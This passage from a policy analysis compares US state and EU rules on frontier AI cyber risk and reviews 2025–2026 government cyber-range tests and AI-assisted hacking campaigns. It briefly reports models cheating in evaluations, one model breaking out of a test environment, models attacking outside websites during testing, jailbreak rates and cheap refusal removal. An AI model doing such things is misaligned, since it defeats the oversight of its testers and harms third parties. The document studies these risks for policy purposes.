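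Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its wording on cyberattacks matches California's in the version given in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to those in California and New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three as consistent. All three laws therefore exclude a cyberattack that a person meaningfully directs, unless another item in the definition applies.

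| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Cyberattacks named | Those without meaningful human oversight | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
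| Independent audits | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | No | No |

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first state AI law in the United States to do so. Companies will have to publish redacted versions of the auditors' reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. California's bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opponents.

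The auditors will assess whether a company has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe enough to publish. A company could therefore pass an audit and still release weights that its own tests showed to be dangerous. The audits should make it harder for a company to claim to have run tests that it didn't. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will also accept compliance with federal rules at least as strict as its own.

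The narrow definition also limits the evidence these laws can produce. NTIA had lacked studies comparing what hackers achieve with and without an open model. Developers may still run and publish such studies, but these laws require assessments only of catastrophic risk. A company can meet that requirement for cyberattacks by testing what its model does autonomously, without measuring how much the model helps a human attacker.

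## The EU AI Act: offensive cyber capability as a systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, while California's legislature was still amending SB 1047. It applies to open and closed models alike, and it lets a regulator seek a model's withdrawal from the market, which the later laws in California, New York and Illinois do not. The Act addresses cyberattacks in an explanatory passage but not in its tests for deciding which models need the closest scrutiny. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025, also covers them.

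### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through products that other companies build on a model.

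Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models have shown. A hacking ability therefore counts as high-impact only if it is near the frontier, however much damage it could do. This works like a marginal-risk test with the best existing models as the baseline, and it assumes that a trailing model adds little risk. That assumption is weakest for open-weight models, because a trailing open model lacks the monitoring that comes with the leading closed one.

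One of the two ways a model can enter the category under Article 51 is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US executive order and SB 1047. The Commission can change it, but the European Commission's official online text, *Article 51*, still had the original number as of 27 July 2026. The developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

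The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its training compute, its test scores, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. Hacking ability isn't on the list, though officials could count it under the test scores. The Commission has advised, in an answer about AI agents, that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model.

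The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small specialised model can be as dangerous as a huge one. The Commission could designate a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ operations if the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. But the model would still have to be general-purpose, so a program trained only to find software flaws might fall outside the rules altogether.

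*Recital 110* of the Act, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles, lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the dangers that international approaches have identified, and mentions finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and using them in operations. It also lists a model's release strategy and the potential to remove its guardrails as influences on systemic risk, and both bear directly on open weights.

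A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. A developer therefore can't be in breach of recital 110, and the Commission can't classify a model based on the recital alone. But once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its developer has a binding duty to assess systemic risks, and recital 110 makes it very hard to argue that cyberattacks are not among them.

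### Why open models lose their exemption

Most developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Article 53(2) exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, because publication already reveals much of what the documentation would contain. An open-weight model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use.

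The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. Recital 104 explains that transparency and an open licence are not reason enough to excuse such a model from the rules. That makes sense for cyberattacks, since publishing a model's architecture tells regulators how it works but does nothing to stop a criminal from using it. The developer must then comply with Article 55 as well, which imposes four duties:

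1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including those arising from the model's development, release or use.
3. Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The fourth duty covers attacks on the developer, such as theft of the weights, while the first two cover attacks made with the model. Article 55 doesn't expressly forbid publishing a dangerous model, but a developer who cannot mitigate a serious risk after publication would struggle to comply with the second duty.

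The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that publishing a model's weights for download counts as placing it on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. It also states that not every fine-tuned version counts as a new model. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the indicative threshold at extra training that uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer remains largely responsible for foreseeable tampering, as it would have under SB 1047.

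### How the wording on cyber offence changed

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, and they consulted companies, researchers and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group working on technical safeguards. The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). A third followed in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July.

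Every version of the code includes "cyber offence" among the main risks. The table compares the wording in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and final text, the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Version | Definition of cyber offence | Examples | Main risks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities" | Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | Six |
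| Second draft | The same, if they "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems | Automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing exploits, scaling up attacks | Five |
| Final | "Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems | Significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact of their operations | Four |

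The first draft came close to treating offensive cyber capability itself as the risk. It would have covered any model good at finding flaws, even one used only by defenders. The second draft required a link to serious attacks, and its drafters explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". The final version keeps the second draft's technical examples, adds operational use, and presents them all as ways a model might lower the barriers to attacks or increase their impact.

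Those last words add uplift to the definition but set no baseline, so a developer could measure it against hacking tools alone or against rival models already on the market.

The final definition is much wider than the one in SB 53, which covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Under the Code, a developer must also consider attacks by human gangs that use the model as an assistant. The Code has no equivalent of SB 1047's $500 million threshold. Mass-produced phishing is a borderline case because it could qualify as "attack scaling" but might not be sophisticated enough.

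The other three risks on the final list are CBRN weapons, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. The cyber offence and CBRN entries both refer to lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors, so the Code treats helping an amateur hacker much like helping an amateur build a CBRN weapon. Unlike the cyber entry, the CBRN entry does not require an attack to be large or sophisticated. NTIA's policy chapters had given biological risk more weight than cyber risk, and SB 53 counts expert help only for CBRN weapons.

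Cyber offence stayed on the list throughout, and the main arguments concerned other risks. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, recounts criticism of the second draft for separating systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", a lower tier that developers only had to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was in the upper tier of that draft but is not among the final four risks.

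### What the drafters relied on

In the second draft, the experts explained how they had chosen the risks. They considered whether "major international frameworks and guidance" already recognised a risk, how quickly harm could spread, whether it could be reversed, and whether a developer could assess the risk. They gave four examples of such frameworks and guidance: the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, agreed by the G7 countries; the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*; an interim report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI; and a paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

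This shows that governments and experts agreed hacking deserves attention, but it is much weaker evidence of how much damage AI models were doing or would do. The interim safety report, from May 2024, had found no substantial evidence yet that general-purpose models could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that favoured attackers. The considerations in the second draft included no experiment on hacking agents or estimate of losses.

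The Code justifies acting on limited evidence by invoking the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. It asks companies to extrapolate from current trends. It also requires them to produce much of the missing evidence, as SB 1047 would have done, and makes each release depend on the results.

### How companies must test for cyber offence

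Developers who sign the Code must assess cyber offence for every model with systemic risk, even if they think the risk is irrelevant. They first write scenarios of how the harm might happen, then test the model, then estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros. The Code doesn't require any particular hacking test, but it lists human uplift studies as one suitable method.

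The testers have to draw out as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could. They may need to fine-tune the model, connect it to tools and give it more computing time. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Fang and colleagues' tests of unmodified open models would not have met this standard.

The Code considers at least 20 working days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that found nobody must allow for the added uncertainty.

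To use the second exception, a company must show that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight tests of general ability and of the risk in question. It must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The earlier model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the earlier model's risks are unacceptable.

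Because a company may disregard minor increases in ability, this exception could let them add up to a large increase over successive releases. The requirement for a fully assessed or older reference model limits this drift, since a company can't just compare each release with the last one it exempted. An open release of a model previously offered only as a hosted service would probably not qualify for the exception, because its safeguards would differ from those of the reference model even if the weights were identical.

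### Setting the limit, and when to stop

Each company sets its own limits. For cyber offence, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also explain why the tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures.

Suppose a company defines three tiers. A model reaches the first if it can exploit a flaw from a published description, the second if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary business software, and the third if it can carry out a whole intrusion into a well-defended network. Tests put the company's new model in the second tier. The company decides it can sell access with identity checks and monitoring, but that publishing the weights would be unacceptable because anyone could then remove the model's refusals. A rival with an equally capable model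 might have set a higher threshold for its second tier, and could decide to publish.

The first draft suggested a more uniform approach to risk tiers. It required a tier at which the risk would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards, and included a question about whether any standard or consensus on such tiers was forming. The final text lets each company set its own tiers, with the same duty to justify them.

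Once a company has set its limits, it may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if the risk is acceptable. If not, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. This rule resembles the release prohibition in SB 1047 and covers published weights. The main differences are that signing the Code is voluntary and that the company sets its own criteria for what is too dangerous.

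### Publishing weights under the Code

The Code's final text has no separate rules for open models. It requires safeguards to be robust against jailbreaking and "fine-tuning attacks", taking the release strategy into account. A company that publishes weights can therefore satisfy the Code only if its safeguards still work after publication or its model is acceptable without them. Few of the safeguards the Code suggests work equally well for open and closed models.

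| Suggested safeguard | On a hosted service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Works, at some cost in useful ability | Mostly survives, though further training may restore what was lost |
| Monitoring and filtering requests and answers | Works while the developer maintains it | Absent on users' own machines |
| Training the model to refuse | Users sometimes get round it | Users can cheaply remove it |
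| Staged access | The developer can widen or narrow access | Delays the release and then ends |

The first safeguard is the hardest to use against cyber offence because it reduces a model's coding ability. That leaves staged access, for which the Code's examples include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The drafters presented withholding weights as a temporary measure that a company might choose. But the rule against proceeding would keep the weights private for as long as the risk stayed unacceptable.

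The rules on theft are easier for open developers, because a company must protect its weights only until it publishes or deletes them. Its defences must be able to stop at least a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Protection still matters for a company that plans to publish, because a thief could take the weights before the company had finished testing them.

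The Code exempts a model from its security rules if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A strong open model from outside the EU would therefore exempt every weaker model, and the Code doesn't explain how to treat a closed model that is weaker overall but better at hacking. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had a similar exception with similar weaknesses.

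Openness can also help a company comply. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, and they can do so by publishing the weights. Developers of open models must also watch for misuse that they can't see directly. Suggested methods include searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. These searches may reveal that a model has been reused, but they will miss most criminals who keep quiet about it.

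### Signatories and the Commission's powers

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Torchio and Goodgeri found that, as of September 2025, Meta was the only one of the largest companies that had refused.

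Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, and none of the leading Chinese developers of open models was on the first list of signatories. The Code's detailed rules on releasing weights therefore did not bind several of the companies for which they mattered most. They must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that they have adequate means of doing so. Torchio and Goodgeri report that the Commission promised signatories a one-year grace period and a more lenient approach to fines.

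The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and take action under Article 93. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a model's weights are already published, any new safeguard would reach only people who download the updated version.

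*Article 93* allows the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a developer to meet its documentation and other general duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The second request requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". The third has no such condition, though the Commission would still have to show that it was necessary. Before making a request, the Commission may open a dialogue with the developer, and it can make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

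These are formally requests, but a developer who intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one risks a fine. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules for general-purpose models, giving false information or refusing access for an evaluation.

The Commission's power to restrict models under Article 93 is much stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones. If the Commission asked the developer of a hosted model to restrict it, the developer could cut off access in a day. The developer of an open-weight model could take the weights down, but Article 93 applies to the model's provider, not to people who already have copies. For open-weight models, the power is therefore most useful before the weights are published.

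The ransomware attack on hospitals used to test SB 1047 shows how the EU rules would work. The model took 2×10²⁶ operations to train, so the Act would presume that it poses systemic risk. A human gang directed the attack, which would probably exclude it under SB 53 but would not exclude it from the EU definition of cyber offence. If the company had signed the Code, it would have had to test the model with its refusals removed. If those tests had shown that a $500 modification made the model competent at breaking into computer systems, the company would have had to explain why publishing the model was acceptable.

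After the attack, the company's reporting deadline would depend on the harm. It would have two days from learning of its model's involvement if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for another serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. But the company might never learn that the gang had used its model.

### Objections to the Code

Nobody has put a number on "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "significantly". If a model let beginners run ordinary ransomware attacks on hundreds of small firms, the attacks would be large-scale but perhaps not sophisticated, and two careful companies could disagree about whether this fell within the definition. Under the Code, readers should resolve doubts by considering how probable and how severe the harm is. The drafters could also defend the lack of numbers by pointing to SB 1047, which set a precise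 threshold. Critics complained that nobody could test a model against a sum of money before release.

Critics also object to letting companies set their own limits. Torchio and Goodgeri report that civil society groups think the Code gives companies "excessive leeway", while some experts think it stretches the Act too far. But a company must give the Commission its reasons in writing, and outside evaluators must usually test the model too. The Commission can then run its own tests. How well these checks work depends on whether officials have the expertise to challenge a company's reasoning. The experts who wrote the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

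The reporting deadline is a more specific problem for open-weight models. A company must give the Commission a full report on its model's risks by the day of release, though the Commission can let the company submit an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 working days later. Officials who found a mistake in the report on a closed model could still ask for changes, but thousands of people might have downloaded an open model before officials had read its report. Torchio and Goodgeri call the arrangement "dangerous" and want companies to share interim reports before release.

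The Commission gets some warning before a powerful model is released. A developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be months before release. According to Recital 112, this is especially valuable for models due for open-source release, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards. A signatory must also finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the Commission a copy within five working days. The framework must include estimates of when the developer's models will reach the next risk tier. Officials should therefore know that a powerful open model is coming, and roughly what its developer would consider too dangerous, before they see the final test results.

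Open developers also complain that they must meet the same standard with fewer tools. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) acknowledged that commitments "may need to be adapted" for freely released weights, but the final text makes few such adaptations. One reply is that a rule about acceptable risk has to consider what the public will actually face, which is an open model without its monitoring. This is persuasive for a model at the frontier, but less so for a trailing model whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere, because its developer still has to go through the assessment or contest the presumption.

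The experts had drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but when it was published they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add tests based on capability, or make it quick to contest the presumption of systemic risk. Raising the threshold alone would relieve many developers of open models, but it would also end the cyber testing requirement for some of the models that criminals could most easily run unobserved.

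## What the evidence showed in 2025 and 2026

When NTIA advised against restricting open weights in July 2024, it had little evidence of how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking, or of criminals using open models. By November 2026, British and American government testers had measured the gap several times, and security companies had described campaigns in which attackers relied on AI models. Open models had become much better at cyberattacks but were still behind the best closed ones, and attackers were using both. It was still unclear how much harm the open releases had added, because nobody had compared similar attackers with and without access to open models.

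### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are isolated networks that experts build with weaknesses in them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone through a chain of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected database, which requires the model to explore the network, steal login details and move between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers count the steps a model completes, so even a failed attempt shows how far it got.

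AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version did better a few weeks later, completing the range in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower includes technology that controls physical equipment, so it is closer to the attacks on critical infrastructure that lawmakers had in mind.

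In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights a few days later. The table combines their results, from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with AISI's earlier ones. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.AI.

| Model | Weights | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Attempts that finished the attack |
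|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models as of July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 finished the attack only about three months after a closed model first did so, but its average number of steps was only roughly level with that of a closed model that was five months old. With so few attempts, the difference between Kimi K3's one success and GLM-5.2's none could be luck, because a model that could finish the attack one time in ten would still fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. The difference in average steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was stronger.

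The range is easier than most real targets. It has no human defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders made sure that a route to the database existed. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had directed it to do so and given it initial access. The joint assessment reached the same conclusion about Kimi K3. The finding is still worrying because many small businesses, schools and clinics probably have networks like these.

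The two institutes also gave the models 41 disclosed flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software, while the strongest US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 kept track of a long attack and recovered from setbacks better than GLM-5.2, but had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

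Kimi K3 was closer to the leading models at moving through a weak network than at writing difficult exploits. Moving through a network matters more to the many criminals who get in with a stolen password, as the attackers of Change Healthcare did in 2024.

### How quickly the ability grew

AISI also has a larger collection of narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

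In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, though AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

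AISI is cautious about these estimates. The longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the test can no longer measure the best models properly. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It limited how much computing each model could use, which made results comparable over time but understated what recent models can do. In July 2026, AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate scores wherever testers miss the cheating.

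### How far open models trailed

NTIA had wanted officials to track the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. AISI published its first such measurement for hacking in July 2026. It matched each new open model with the closed model whose scores were closest and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

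On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and another closed model, both released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking at release. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated attack was more than seven months.

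AISI treats the simulated attack as the weaker evidence, partly because AISI has only a few ranges. It also can't always tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

The more important caveat is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out no later than February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI did not predict that open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule. Kimi K3's poor results on difficult exploits show that at least one leading open model had not repeated them by July.

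CAISI's evaluations, which began in 2025, cover more subjects and are less uniform. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He was warning the models' users, but evidence that a model puts its users at risk, for example because it is easy to trick into leaking their passwords, does not show that it would be more useful to hackers.

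CAISI (2025) then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight predecessor of Kimi K3. On one set of cyber tasks it scored 50.5%, against 65.6% for GPT-5. On another it scored 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. On the second set, an American open-weight model therefore outscored a Chinese one, although the debate has mostly been about Chinese models.

CAISI (2026) found a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro across five subjects, although the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested about two. On 285 difficult hacking challenges, the model scored an estimated 32%, based on a subset of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The two governments agreed more closely about GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged that this model's gap was smaller in hacking than overall, with cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a gap of four months, and overall ability similar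 to that of a model six months older.

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and in June GLM-5.2 made similar narrow cyber skills available for download. A review as long as NTIA's that began when Opus 4.6 came out would have ended in November.

### Refusals and prices

These comparisons measure what a model can do, which differs from what a criminal can get it to do. For the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes switched off the filters and other outer safeguards on the American closed models, because refusals would have hidden how capable the models were. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. The gap between a closed model's score of 28.5 steps and Kimi K3's 17 therefore doesn't show which model would be more useful to a criminal, who would first have to get past the closed model's safeguards.

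Open models had weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers retried a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In CAISI's 2025 tests, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that anyone running a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

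Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, so the fairer comparison is on tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, which cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference would matter little to an attacker with one valuable target, but it would matter to someone attacking thousands of organisations in the hope that a few are careless.

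As of August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5's researchers thought the model cost too much for hackers to run, which suggests that criminals may not use the strongest open model.

### Which models attackers used

Reports of real attacks come mostly from AI developers and security companies. These are the main cases.

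| Case | Reported by | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude | Closed |
| Criminals preparing mass attacks with a zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Google | Unclear | Unclear |
| Investment and romance scams run from Cambodia, July 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Closed |
| Chinese state-linked groups, August 2026 | TeamT5 | Often DeepSeek, sometimes Claude Code | Mostly open |
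| Attacks on more than 200 organisations, October 2026 | CrowdStrike | Mainly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | Mostly open |

Anthropic could work out how much of the 2025 espionage campaign was automated because it hosted the model the intruder used. Google's case went further in that it involved an unpatched flaw. According to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Google judged with "high confidence" that AI had helped develop the exploit. In 2024, GPT-4 had rarely managed to exploit a flaw without a published description of it. Google's finding does not show that a model found the flaw or worked alone.

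RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote in September 2026 that most documented criminal activity had used closed models. This is true of the known cases, but developers of closed models can see misuse and report it, while nobody can do that for a downloaded model. Investigators must rely on what attackers leave behind, such as the scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained. Closed models may therefore account for most documented cases partly because their misuse is easier to detect.

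RUSI's statement also predates the autumn attacks that made DeepSeek's role much more visible. TeamT5 had already reported that Chinese state-linked groups were using DeepSeek to scout targets and write exploits. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers chose DeepSeek first because it was fairly powerful and had "very low cyber guardrails". He said Western models were highly sought after, but their guardrails took more effort to bypass. Some groups made that effort. One used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. Another, a small company that sold hacking software, consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

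### The attacks of October 2026

On 17 October 2026, a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. Within 11 days the group had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

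Estimates of how many attacks succeeded depend on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, but that figure includes intrusions it considered likely with only moderate confidence. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports both numbers.

The agents' main contribution was speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike thought this probably let one operator attack more targets at once than they could by hand, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). The techniques were familiar. The intruders reached one Greek government body with the help of keys from a 2022 data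 export, and the victim had probably never changed those keys.

This fits what CrowdStrike had reported before. In 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026), attackers used AI to "accelerate, optimize, and troubleshoot existing techniques". ASIS International's *CrowdStrike Threat Hunting Report 2026* (2026) adds that they most often used it to produce malicious files and commands. Good basic security would have made organisations safer from all of this. But attackers who work faster may reach small organisations with weak security that they might otherwise never have got round to.

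A person still directed the campaign, instructing the agents in Chinese and telling them which route to try. Google researcher Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The cyberattack item in the California, New York and Illinois laws covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so the largest known campaign using an open-weight model would probably fall outside it. The EU's Code of Practice has no such condition, so a company that signed it would have to consider attacks like these.

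In the incidents that came closest to the American definition, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outside websites during testing, although nobody intended the attacks. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments but did not try to attack other companies' websites.

It is less clear how much published weights contributed to Vapor Panda's campaign. DeepSeek both publishes its models and sells hosted access to them. If the group used the hosted service, the attack would have worked just as well with the weights kept private, and DeepSeek could have noticed and cut it off. If the group ran its own copy, DeepSeek could have done neither. Hosted access would have been cheap. The planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. At the list prices CAISI recorded for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that input would cost roughly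 $20 to $2,400, depending on how much repeated text the service could reuse.

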